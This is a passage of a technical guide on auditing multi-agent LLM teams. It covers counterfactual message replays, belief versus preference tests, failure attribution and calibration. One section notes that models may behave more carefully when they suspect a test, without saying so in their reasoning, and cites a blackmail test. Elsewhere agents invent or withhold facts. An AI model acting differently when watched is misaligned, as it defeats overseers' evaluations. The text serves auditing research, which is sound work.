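Every method in this section except reading the chain of thought requires the model's activations, so an auditor needs open weights or the developer's help. With open weights, the hardware requirements can be modest. Prakash and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on two graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, along with already trained readers for several open models.

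If the receiver is a closed model, the auditor can give its developer the saved context, the labelled cases and the planned controls, and ask for the probe's scores. Running the saved context through an open model would show how that model interpreted "hold", not how the receiver did. It is best to settle on the probe and the threshold before the developer runs the probe on the disputed message, so that neither side can adjust them to suit the result.

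## Testing whether an agent acts on the belief attributed to it

An auditor without access to a model's activations can still observe what the agent does. In the 1990s, designers of software agents argued over whether an outsider could establish an agent's beliefs from its behavior.

### The dispute over what messages mean

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, published a standard language so that agents from different builders could understand each other. In its library of message types, FIPA (2002) defines each type by what the sender believes and intends, an approach it had taken since at least 1997. An agent *i* that sends agent *j* an "inform" message with the content φ must intend *j* to believe φ and must meet the condition

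$$B_i\varphi \wedge \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\,\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\,\varphi).$$

The first part means that *i* believes φ. The second part means that *i* does not think *j* already has a view on φ, whether firm (*Bif*) or tentative (*Uif*). If "hold" were an "inform" message about a fault, the receiver could conclude that the maintenance agent believed the fault existed and wanted the receiver to believe it too. According to FIPA, whether the receiver should believe it depends on how much it trusts the sender. Because of the condition on *j*, a maintenance agent that knows its warning has convinced the receiver can't properly send it again.

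An outsider can't tell from a message whether its sender believes it. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, therefore looked for definitions that would let an independent observer determine whether an agent complied with them. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, explained that checking a sender against FIPA's definitions requires proving that its program believes what it sends, and that nobody knew how to attribute such beliefs to a program.

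Wooldridge's alternative replaces belief with knowledge in the possible-worlds sense, treating the program's memory and its position in the code as the agent's local state. An agent may send "inform" only if it knows the content in this sense, whether or not it stores the content anywhere. An observer who has the agents' programs can translate them into a logical formula and try to prove that the agents always meet this requirement. Wooldridge offered this method as a proof of concept. It doesn't work for language-model agents, because nobody can derive a usable formula from billions of weights.

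Munindar Singh argued that independently built agents differ too much for anyone to determine their beliefs in a uniform way, and proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. For example, a plant's rules might require any agent that sends "hold" to file its inspection report within an hour, and to notify every recipient if it withdraws the finding. Anyone with the log can check whether the agent followed both rules. But an agent that invents a fault still complies with them if it files its report on time.

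| What defines a message | What an outsider needs | What the outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's beliefs and intentions (FIPA) | A way to attribute beliefs to a program | Without such a way, only the message's form |
| The sender's knowledge (Wooldridge) | The agents' programs | Whether the sender had the information it passed on |
| Public commitments (Singh) | The rules, the log and later events | Whether the sender did what the message bound it to do |

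Commitments are probably the best basis for rules between organisations that won't let each other inspect their agents, but they don't help an auditor who has to find out what a receiving agent believed.

### A definition of belief based on behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt defined belief only in terms of what agents do. Under their definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates this definition.

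The paper illustrates this definition with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat, and the attacker sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The attacker gains by attacking a weak defender or by leaving a strong one alone. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. A weak defender that retreats is attacked and gets 1 point, while one that bluffs by defending avoids an attack and gets 2. So the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. When a weak defender bluffs, the attacker stays away, as it would if it had observed that the defender was strong. It would have attacked if it had observed that the defender was weak. By the definition, the attacker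 falsely believes that the defender is strong.

Both types defend, so the signal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the attacker's probability stays at 0.9. The bluff therefore didn't produce this belief. To find out whether a message caused a belief, an auditor has to compare what happens with and without the message.

The definition also treats belief as all or nothing, with a threshold that depends on the stakes. A receiver that puts the probability of a fault at 0.31 leaves the pump running when a stop costs 4, just as it would after observing a sound pump, so it counts as believing that the pump is sound. If a stop cost 3, the same receiver would stop the pump and count as believing that it is faulty. If the receiver's instructions forbade it to stop any pump, it might behave the same way after observing a sound pump as after observing a faulty one, and the definition would attribute no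 belief about the pump to it.

Even so, the definition partly solves Wooldridge's problem if the auditor can rerun the agent. The auditor can test whether the maintenance agent was sincere by checking whether it acts as though it had observed a fault, for example by seeing whether it orders a new seal. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks for deception by going through every possible setting of a game. That worked for two tiny games, but they expect that larger problems may require sampling, and auditing language-model agents does require it.

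### Replaying the receiver with the message changed

1. Restore the receiver's context as it stood when it had read "hold" but not yet responded. Connect it to simulated tools, so that stopping the pump has no real effect.
2. Prepare several versions of the context. One keeps "hold", one removes it, and one replaces it with the opposite message, "no fault found". Another replaces it with direct proof of its content, such as a reading from the receiver's own sensor that shows a cracked casing. The definition also calls for a version with proof that the pump is sound.
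3. Make the same change wherever the message left a trace, including summaries, the shared task list and other agents' quotations of it.
4. Run each version many times and compare how often the receiver stops the pump.

When the auditor removes "hold", the finished inspection should stay in the context, so that the receiver sees that no message followed it. If the auditor removes the inspection too, a receiver with an even prior should stop the pump, just as it should after "hold".

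These invented results show how the versions work together. Each number is the percentage of replays in which the receiver stops the pump.

| Explanation | "Hold" | Silence | "No fault found" | Proof of a fault | Proof of a sound pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It relied on the message | 90 | 10 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| It suspected a fault anyway and ignored the message | 90 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| It stops the pump whatever it learns | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
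| It took "hold" to mean "carry on" | 10 | 90 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| It suspected nothing and ignored the message | 10 | 10 | 10 | 95 | 5 |
| It won't stop the pump even for a proven fault | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the live run, an auditor sees one action after "hold", which can't tell the first three rows apart, or the last three.

The last row need not involve any belief about the pump. The receiver may not mind a breakdown, may fail to use its belief when choosing, or may think that stopping pumps is somebody else's job. When Moore and colleagues asked their psychiatrist agent why nobody had ordered a strep test, it replied, "Because we don't do strep tests. That is done by a pediatrician." An auditor who took the missing test as a sign that this agent had ruled out an infection would have been wrong.

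### Messages that carry information but change nothing

A message can be informative, and the team can do well, even if the receiver doesn't use the message. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case with pairs of small neural networks. In each round, the two agents saw a new table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. In games with two actions each, some agents learned to signal what they were about to do. The mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202. It was almost the same, 0.198, when the researchers trained new pairs in which a random message replaced each real one before the other agent saw it.

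This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so the message reflected the action as a by-product. When the researchers used separate networks for the two choices, the figure fell to 0.028. In the ordinary games, changing a message had practically no effect on the receiver's action in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The sender's action was about as predictable from the payoffs as from the message.

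Lowe and colleagues call it *positive signalling* when messages are related to what the sender observes or does, and *positive listening* when they influence the receiver. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2020 survey, points out that task success depends directly on communication only in games built around it, and therefore treats causal influence as the test of whether agents communicate in more complex settings. Language-model agents are far more capable than the networks in these games, but each of them also writes its messages and its tool calls with one network, so even if the maintenance agent's messages predict its own next actions, that isn't evidence that the receiver used them.

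To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues hold the situation fixed, try each possible message, and calculate the mutual information between the message and the receiver's action. Suppose "hold" and silence are equally likely, and the receiver stops the pump in 90% of replays after "hold" and 10% after silence. The influence is then

$$1 - H(0.1) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

The score of 0.531 bits is nearly twice the 0.278 bits that the message carries about the pump, because the receiver's action follows the message more closely than the message follows the pump. The score shows whether the message affected the receiver's action, but not whether the receiver understood it. A receiver that took "hold" to mean "carry on", and so stopped the pump in 10% of replays with "hold" and 90% of those without it, would also score 0.531.

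Two of their warnings apply to replays. The first is that pooling different situations can hide an effect. If an agent truthfully announces its move and the best reply depends on the payoffs, the receiver's replies to any one message may split evenly over many games, and the message will seem to have no influence. An auditor should therefore compare versions within each saved context before combining contexts. The second is that deleting messages can disrupt a neural network's behavior just because the input is unfamiliar, even if the messages meant nothing. A language model might react similarly to a gap in a numbered list of messages. Replacing "hold" with a neutral message avoids the gap.

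*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool for making such edits by hand. The user can pause a team of agents, send a message to one or all of them, or reset the team to an earlier point and edit the messages there. A visual overview helps with long conversations. New messages join the same queue as the agents' own, so a question asked this way becomes part of the conversation in that branch. The out-of-band queries of Moore and colleagues are therefore safer for asking about beliefs. AGDebugger looks most useful for finding out which message matters. A script can then do the repeated runs.

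### How many replays are enough

Language models choose partly at random, so one replay of each version proves little. Suppose the receiver stops the pump at a rate of *p*₁ in one version and *p*₂ in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the auditor needs about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

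replays of each version.

| Stopping rates in the two versions | Replays of each version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |

Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of replays needed. The formula isn't reliable when that number is very small. For rates of 10% and 90% it gives 3 replays, but 10 would be a more sensible minimum. An auditor who compares the original with three other versions has three chances of a false alarm, and needs about a third more replays to keep the total risk at 5%.

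The message may have had an effect even if the test finds no difference. If the receiver stops the pump in 25 of 50 replays with "hold" and 25 of 50 without it, the true rates could still differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The auditor should report that range.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

Suppose the receiver leaves the pump running after the message "hold", when the penalty is 4 for stopping and 10 for missing a fault. It may believe that the probability of a fault is 0.31, which makes running the right choice because the expected penalty is 3.1, less than 4. It may instead believe that the probability is 0.8 and weigh the penalties differently from its instructions.

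The auditor can replay the decision with the stated cost of a stop set to every whole number from 1 to 9. A receiver that accepts the stated costs stops the pump as long as a stop costs less than ten times its probability of a fault. It should therefore switch to running near 3.1 if it believes 0.31, and near 8 if it believes 0.8. (A switch near 8 would mean that the live decision was a lapse, since such a receiver should have stopped the pump at a cost of 4.)

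In practice the receiver switches gradually. Suppose that it is replayed 20 times at each cost, and that it stops the pump 20, 19, 11, 4 and 1 times at costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and never at higher costs. The switching point is then a little above 3, with a margin of error of about 0.3. Even five replays at each cost, 45 in all, would be enough to tell a switching point of 3 from one of 8.

But a switch near 3.1 doesn't prove that the receiver believes 0.31. A receiver that believes 0.8 will also switch there if it treats every stop as 2.58 times as costly as stated, or if it adds 4.9 to the cost of every stop, perhaps because it expects complaints. To tell these receivers apart, the auditor can double the cost of a missed fault, and repeat the whole test with proof of a fault in place of "hold". The table gives the stopping cost at which each receiver switches. The auditor will have to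 try some stopping costs well above 9.

| Receiver | "Hold", missed fault costs 10 | "Hold", missed fault costs 20 | Proof, missed fault costs 10 | Proof, missed fault costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.31, accepts the costs | 3.1 | 6.2 | 10 | 20 |
| Believes 0.8, accepts the costs | 8 | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| Believes 0.8, multiplies the cost of a stop by 2.58 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Believes 0.8, adds 4.9 to the cost of a stop | 3.1 | 11.1 | 5.1 | 15.1 |

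Proof fixes the probability at 1, so the last two columns depend only on how the receiver weighs costs. The auditor can recover the belief by dividing the rise between the "hold" columns by the rise between the proof columns. This gives 8/10, or 0.8, in the bottom row and 3.1/3.9, also 0.8 apart from rounding, in the row above.

Some explanations stay tangled however many costs the auditor tries:

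- **The message may change what the receiver cares about.** A receiver may fear blame for ignoring a written warning. If it believes 0.31 but treats a missed fault as 2.58 times as costly once someone has warned it, it will make the same choices as one that believes 0.8 and accepts the costs. Proof from a sensor doesn't help, because the blame comes with the warning.
- **The stated costs may be evidence.** A receiver may infer that a plant which puts the cost of a stop at 1 has a spare pump ready, or expects this one to fail. Its belief then changes along with the cost.
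- **A gradual switch has two possible causes.** Each copy may hold the same belief and choose erratically, or the copies may reach different beliefs and each act on its own. Both can produce the same counts.

For the last of these, the auditor can save each copy after it has reasoned but before it acts. One branch from each saved copy then acts, and another answers a question about the probability of a fault. If the copies that report higher probabilities are also the ones that stop the pump, differing beliefs explain at least part of the spread. For the first, the auditor needs evidence other than the choices, such as the agent's own answers or its activations.

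### Comparing stated beliefs with choices

The copies of the receiver reported an average probability of 0.70 after "hold". If the receiver acts on that number and accepts the stated costs, it should switch near 7. If it switches near 4 and the proof versions show that it accepts the costs, its choices reflect a probability of about 0.4, and the receiver isn't acting on the number it reported. Repeating the comparison after silence makes the test stricter. A receiver that reports 0.70 after "hold" and 0.20 after silence should switch 5 points lower after silence.

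The pump table helps in interpreting recent studies of stated belief and choice. Smolin and Wilder's predictions ranked the outcomes well for highly capable models. But a ranking doesn't depend on where the threshold lies, so a model that treated every stop as 2.58 times its actual cost could score just as well. The result is therefore good evidence that a model orders cases consistently, but weaker evidence that it uses the costs in its instructions, which their comparison of thresholds tests better.

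Yamin and colleagues found that decisions can reveal information that reported probabilities leave out, so an auditor who treats the reported probabilities as complete could underestimate what the receiver inferred. Okcu and colleagues' model walked into walls it could correctly report. It is hard to think of a preference that would explain this, so it seems more likely that the model failed to act on what it believed.

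Gao and colleagues' Werewolf games most closely resemble a working team, since the agents exchanged messages and acted on them. Replaying the same decisions with an agent's role made public would give the other agents the equivalent of proof. It would also show how often agents still depart from the recommended decisions when nobody can be wrong about the role.

### When the agent may recognise a test

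A replay can look artificial if, for example, proof of a fault appears just when the receiver needs it, or stopping the plant costs far less than it would in reality. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would in real use. Its written reasoning won't necessarily reveal the suspicion, as Claude Opus 4.6's blackmail test showed.

Suspicion distorts the comparison least when it affects every version equally. If it raises the stopping rate by 10 points both with "hold" and with silence, the difference between the two rates is unchanged. It distorts the comparison more when one version looks more artificial than another, or when it pushes every rate to 0% or 100%. For example, a receiver that relied on "hold" in the live run but always stops the pump when tested would appear to stop it regardless of what it learns.

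The auditor can check for this by replaying past decisions without any edits. If the live receiver stopped the pump in 12 of 40 logged cases and the unedited replays stop it in 31 of the same 40, something about the replays has changed its behaviour, and the edited versions can't be trusted either. The cause may be suspicion or an ordinary fault, such as a wrong setting. If the rates match, the auditor still has to make the edits plausible. The best material comes from the plant's own records, such as a real sensor report from another day and costs within the range the receiver has seen before. The auditor can also ask separate copies of the receiver, after they act, whether anything looked odd. If their answers mention a test far more often for one version than for the others, that version needs rewriting.

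An auditor can sometimes make the comparison without editing any messages, because messages arrive late and the log may contain decisions that the receiver took just before "hold" reached it. No agent could mistake those for a test. But late messages may be more common when the plant is busy, which could also affect whether the receiver stops a pump. Lowe and colleagues point out that a measure of influence has to account for everything else that could affect the receiver's action. If an auditor finds the same effect in late messages and in replays, the evidence is stronger than either provides alone, because neither a busy plant nor suspicion of a test could explain both results.

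## Finding whether an inference failed in the message, the choice of evidence or its use

Replays can establish that a receiver acted on a false belief without showing how it came to hold that belief. When the evidence was spread over several agents, the mistake may lie with any of them. Suppose a customer ordered one type of connector and received the other. An ordering agent knows which type the customer ordered, a warehouse agent knows which type arrived, and a third agent, the dispatcher, wrongly tells the customer that the two match. This could have happened in several ways:

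- Both agents could send only a probability, and each correctly reported a 50% chance of a match.
- The ordering agent sent the type, but the warehouse agent chose to report that the box was undamaged.
- Both agents sent the types, and the dispatcher compared them wrongly.

Chu and Shen name the three requirements that failed here. *Sufficiency* means the message format can carry the information the conclusion needs. *Selection* means senders pick out the relevant evidence, and *utilization* means the receiver uses it correctly. The dispatcher's error looks the same whichever requirement fails, but each failure needs a different repair.

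### Reporting loss

To measure what a team loses when its agents send probabilities instead of evidence, Chu and Shen define the *reporting loss*:

$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P^*) - H(Y \mid S, U) = I(Y; U \mid S, P^*).$$

*Y* is the yes-or-no outcome, *S* is the information all the agents share, and *U* is all their private evidence. *P*\* is the list of probabilities the agents would report if each reasoned perfectly from the information it had. Each *H* is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains for an ideal reader, who gets the reports in the first term and the evidence in the second. The right-hand side is the same quantity written as mutual information, which measures how much the evidence would still reveal about the outcome to someone who already had the reports. Since *P*\* assumes perfect reports, the loss comes entirely from the format, not from the agents' errors.

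For the connectors, both reports are 50% whatever the agents saw, so an ideal reader of the reports still has 1 bit of uncertainty. A reader who gets the types has none, so the reporting loss is 1 bit, which is all the information available.

Two reports of 50% can also be very informative. Suppose two agents independently inspect a spare pump that had a one-in-five chance of being faulty, and each makes a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each correctly reports a 50% chance of a fault. Both reports include the same prior odds of 1:4, so a reader should multiply the reported odds and divide by the prior odds once: 1 × 1 ÷ ¼ = 4, or 80%. With *n* agents, the reader divides *n* − 1 times. This rule, *corrected pooling*, gives the exact answer whenever the agents' private evidence is independent given the outcome and the shared information. The evidence about the connectors doesn't meet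 that condition, and neither did the two random bits when the secret was whether they differed. An auditor therefore needs to know how the evidence arose to judge what a reader can infer from two reported probabilities.

Chu and Shen tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, using the same model for all the agents in each test. In a longer version of the connector task, the product also had to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. With at most 64 tokens of messages, corrected pooling got 44 of 60 cases right for every model, while forwarding the facts to a final reader got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right individual probabilities, so the message format caused their pooling errors.

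Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as the score of 44, because 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible. No rule based on the reports could beat always answering "incompatible" over the full set, because the reports contain no information about the connectors and so never make compatibility more than 50% likely.

Another task had nine versions, with calculated losses from 0 to 1 bit. For the 27B model, the measured penalty for pooling was within 0.03 bits of the calculated loss. The match was much poorer for the 9B model, which made errors in its own estimates and in reading the full evidence.

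A reporting loss of zero doesn't rule out a failed inference, because the loss is calculated for an ideal reader. Suppose one agent sees the type of connector ordered, another sees the type delivered, and each reports the chance that the two match. If 60% of connectors, ordered or delivered, are of one type and the rest are of another, each agent reports 60% or 40%, which reveals the type it saw. Two reports of 40% therefore mean that the connectors certainly match, but corrected pooling puts the chance of a match at 29%. The auditor should check the rule that combined the reports as well as the loss.

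### Choosing what to send

Chu and Shen's lookup task tests the choice of evidence. One agent holds a table and another knows which entry the team needs. With tables of 16 or 64 entries and the same 64-token limit, both Qwen models got 100 of 100 cases right when the agent that knew the entry spoke first. When the agent with the table had to send rows without receiving a query, a fixed rule that sent them in order until it reached the limit got 74 right.

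The needed row reached the reader in only 29 of those cases, so at least 45 of the 74 right answers were guesses. An auditor who checked only the answers would have missed nearly two thirds of the cases where the row didn't arrive. Models that chose the rows themselves did a little worse than the fixed rule (66 and 69 right), partly because they sent fewer rows than would fit.

Asking first helps because naming one of *K* entries takes only log₂ *K* bits and the reply takes one more, while a sender that doesn't know the query has to send about *K* bits to be reliable. For 1,024 entries, asking first takes 11 bits instead of roughly 1,024. The advantage disappeared when everyone knew the query from the start. It also disappeared for these table sizes when a program wrote the table in a compact code, because the whole table then fitted within the limit. So changing either who speaks first or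 the format could repair the fixed rule's 26 errors.

Asking first works only if the agent sends a query. Gemma left out the query in 32 of 50 exchanges, and in 31 of those it sent an empty message that passed the format check. The team got 35 right, compared with 37 for the fixed rule. The reader was right in all 16 cases where both the query and the needed row arrived.

The sender's instructions can also cause a bad choice of evidence. When agents discussed the longer connector task in turns, Qwen3.5-27B got 7 of 60 cases wrong. A needed fact was missing in all seven, and the model answered correctly when it had all the facts. The protocol gave the first speaker 21 tokens and advised it to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have taken only 19. Replacing the model would have left the bad advice in place.

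### Using what arrives

The reader given a complete table of 1,024 entries got 22 of 25 answers right, and all 25 with a larger reasoning allowance, so it failed only in using the evidence. Asking first also got all 25 right at the smaller allowance. It delivered 28 tokens instead of 244 but used about eight times as much inference, so a shorter message can require more inference overall.

One case can contain more than one failure. Qwen3.5-9B made 18 errors in the lookup protocols where agents spoke in turn, and in all of them the query never reached the reader. Without the query, the reader should have answered 50%. In 17 of the 18 cases the reader answered 0% or 100%, so it misused a message that was already inadequate.

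In these experiments, a program copied each selected fact into the message, so a sender could leave a fact out but couldn't change it. The experiments therefore don't cover errors such as a deployed warehouse agent writing the wrong type.

### A procedure for a deployed team

1. Collect from the saved contexts everything the agents had when the receiver drew its conclusion, and compute the exact answer if there is one. If the combined evidence doesn't settle the question, the team lacked distributed knowledge of the answer.
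2. Give several copies of the receiver all of that evidence in its original form, with the live agent's model and settings. If they get the answer wrong, the receiver would probably have failed even with perfect messages. A longer reasoning allowance or a stronger model is the first thing to try.
3. Compare each fact that reached the live receiver with the sender's context, to catch any that changed on the way.
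4. Compute what the delivered messages permitted. If they supported the right answer as well as the full evidence did, the receiver misused them.
5. If they did not, ask whether any message within the format and length limit could have carried what was missing. If none could, the format failed. Otherwise the sender chose badly, and the auditor should find out whether it had any way of knowing what the receiver needed.

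For the dispatcher, who told the customer that the connectors matched when they didn't, the results would look like this.

| What the dispatcher received | Chance of a match the messages permit | What copies given both types answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50%" and "50%", with no other format allowed | 50% | No match | Format |
| The ordered type and "box undamaged" | 50% | No match | Selection |
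| Both types | 0% | No match | Use of these particular messages |
| Both types | 0% | Match | Use, even with everything in plain form |
| The ordered type and a wrong delivered type | 100% | No match | False report |

In the first two rows, the dispatcher also made its own mistake, because 50% was too low to justify telling the customer anything definite.

### When there is no exact answer

For most questions in a real plant, nobody can compute the exact answer, so the copies that get all the evidence serve as the reference. The gap between their answers and the team's is only an estimate of what the team lost by dividing the evidence, because the copies can be wrong too. When Chu and Shen's 9B model read the full evidence in the nine-version task, 19 of its 288 answers were invalid. With the penalty for those included, pooled probabilities looked better than complete facts in six of the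 nine versions, which is impossible for an ideal reader.

The auditor can check the reference by giving the same evidence to a different model or to an engineer. Old cases in which someone later took the pump apart provide a better check. The auditor can divide the evidence from such a case among copies of the agents, as the live system would have, and run the team again. The auditor can also put a known fault into a run that went well. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, whose developers used planted faults and counterfactual replays to label training data for a model that traces failures. If the copies answer in probabilities, their calibration also matters.

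### Benchmarks that divide the evidence

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts experiments on human groups to create HiddenBench, which also compares a team with a single agent that has all the information. In one task, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people. They all know seven facts, which favour the wrong places, and each knows one more fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The bridge seems usable to an agent that knows only one of these facts. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

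Across 65 tasks and 15 models, teams of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best team, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. To find the cause, Li, Naito and Shirado took 18 tasks and attached everything each agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 teams and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash teams. These agents could use the evidence once they had it, so they had failed in choosing what to send. Accuracy for GPT-4.1 teams also rose to 80.0% when, in each of two rounds before a vote, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason to doubt the leading option.

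The 30.1% is little guide to how often working teams fail, because the tasks are designed as traps. The benchmark includes 57 of them because GPT-4.1 agents usually failed them before discussion but usually solved them with all the facts. Human groups fell for the traps too, scoring 38.5% on three of the tasks after discussion, compared with 60.4% with full information.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 32 puzzles without a misleading set of shared facts. For each model, it compared one copy that had the whole puzzle with two copies that each had part of it. The pairs usually did worse, though stronger models lost less. In failed conversations, the models more often invented facts, left questions unasked, didn't try to combine their views, or accepted a partner's answer without recomputing it. Adding instructions against all four recovered about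 38% of the loss. Without the instruction to recompute, the recovery fell to about 10%, so much of the trouble in these puzzles seems to have been how the receiver treated its partner's answer. HiddenBench found the bottleneck in sending. The two results don't conflict, but an auditor can't assume that either applies to a given team.

### Taxonomies of failure

A different approach is to read many failed logs and classify what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) produced the best-known classification, MAST, which has 14 kinds of failure under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists rates for these kinds. Withholding information accounts for only 0.8% of failures, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%, failing to ask for clarification for 6.8%, and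 a mismatch between reasoning and action for 13.2%.

The 0.8% rate of withholding seems hard to reconcile with HiddenBench's results. The rate may be low because ordinary tasks don't leave decisive facts in only one agent's context. But an omission is also hard to spot in a log unless the reader compares the messages with the information the sender had, so withholding may be more common than 0.8%.

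Finding an error in a failed run doesn't show that the error caused the failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,211 failed debates and examined 500 successful ones, 91.2% of which also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups. A wrong framing that persisted across rounds appeared in 60% of failures and 8% of successes. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because a debate that never drops a wrong framing will usually end in a wrong answer.

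### Naming the step that failed

*Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step that made a team fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) proposed using language models for this. A model could read the whole log at once, read it step by step, or repeatedly choose the half that contained the mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on Who&When, the 2025 paper's benchmark. The table gives the percentage of logs in which each model named the right agent, then the percentage in which it named the right step.

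| Model | Short logs (9 steps on average) | Long logs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 / 50.8 | 57.1 / 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 / 52.4 | 67.9 / 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 / 42.9 | 67.9 / 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 / 46.0 | 78.6 / 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 / 50.8 | 82.1 / 35.7 |

All the percentages for long logs are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test set has 28 of them. If so, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 on steps by one log.

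Missing information explains part of the low scores. Who&When records what agents wrote but not what they read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that a developer couldn't reliably find the fault from these records in at least 21% of cases. Their own benchmark has full records of 220 failures. With all the available information, including the correct answer to the task, their attribution agent found the right step 30.3% of the time, compared with 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Letting it also rerun the system from suspect steps raised its accuracy from 30.3% to only 33.3%.

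People don't always agree on the failing step either. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), all three annotators picked the same point of failure in 73.9% of cases. Some of this disagreement is about which step counts as the failing one. Suppose the warehouse agent reports the wrong type and a checking agent misses the error. Zheng and colleagues look for the earliest error that caused the failure, so they would blame the warehouse agent. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which the failure became inevitable, so they would blame the checker. An auditor can report both faults, since the operator will probably want to repair both.

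## Checking whether reported probabilities can be relied on across a conversation

An agent that receives the message "this pump is 80% likely to be faulty" has to decide how far to rely on that number. An auditor can check this by collecting past cases in which the sender reported 80% and counting how many of those pumps were faulty. Knowing the sender's prior would also help, but nobody can observe a prior directly, let alone confirm that two agents share one.

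The same count can settle a difference between priors that reasoning alone can't. For example, two receivers arrived at 0.80 and 0.31 after the same "hold" because they started from different priors. If the plant's records show that 80% of the pumps that received a "hold" were faulty, then the even prior suited this plant, not the prior of 0.1.

### Calibration within a conversation

Reported probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the reported things happen. Calibration alone is a modest requirement. If one pump in ten is faulty, an agent that reports a 0.1 probability of a fault for every pump is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone tell which pumps are faulty.

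A calibrated forecast can also stop being reliable once a second agent has reported. Suppose half the pumps are faulty. Agents A and B inspect each pump independently, with the same error rates as the maintenance agent, and each agent reports a fault probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. Of the pumps for which B reports 0.8, 80% are faulty, but the figure is 94% where A also reported 0.8 and 50% where A reported 0.2. B's forecasts are *cross-calibrated* with respect to A's if they stay calibrated when the cases are split by A's report. B could achieve this by reading A's report first, combining it with its own inspection, and then sending 0.94, 0.50 or 0.06.

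A conversation is *conversation-calibrated* if the first forecast is calibrated and every later one is cross-calibrated with respect to the forecast just before it. An auditor can test this with only the pairs of consecutive forecasts and the outcomes.

### What calibrated agents can achieve

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, study two parties that face a new case each day and see different information about it. They take turns predicting a number between 0 and 1 until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then learn the outcome. They need no common prior. If both are close enough to conversation-calibrated, then on all but a share δ of the days they agree within

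$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

rounds. A Bayesian reasoner with a correct prior meets the condition automatically, so the result also covers agents of the kind in Aumann's theorem.

The proof tracks squared error. On days when one party predicted 0.3 and the other replied 0.5, the outcomes average 0.5 because the reply is cross-calibrated, so the reply's average squared error is lower by (0.5 − 0.3)², or 0.04. Any disagreement larger than ε therefore reduces the error by more than ε². While more than a share δ of the days remain unsettled, each round lowers the average error over all days by more than ε²δ. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so this can't go on for more than 1/(ε²δ) rounds. (The 2 in the bound allows for imperfect calibration.) For the same reason, the final predictions are more accurate on average than either party's first ones.

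With ε and δ both at 0.1, the worst-case bound is 2,000 rounds, far longer than any conversation an auditor is likely to read. Collina and colleagues also prove a version in which the parties exchange recommended actions and stop when each considers the other's recommendation nearly as good as its own. The bound for that version is 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds at the same values. For more than two parties, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of parties.

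None of this guarantees that the agents pool their evidence. Chu and Shen's connector agents, with their two uninformative reports of 50%, are conversation-calibrated.

### Sending probabilities or proposed actions

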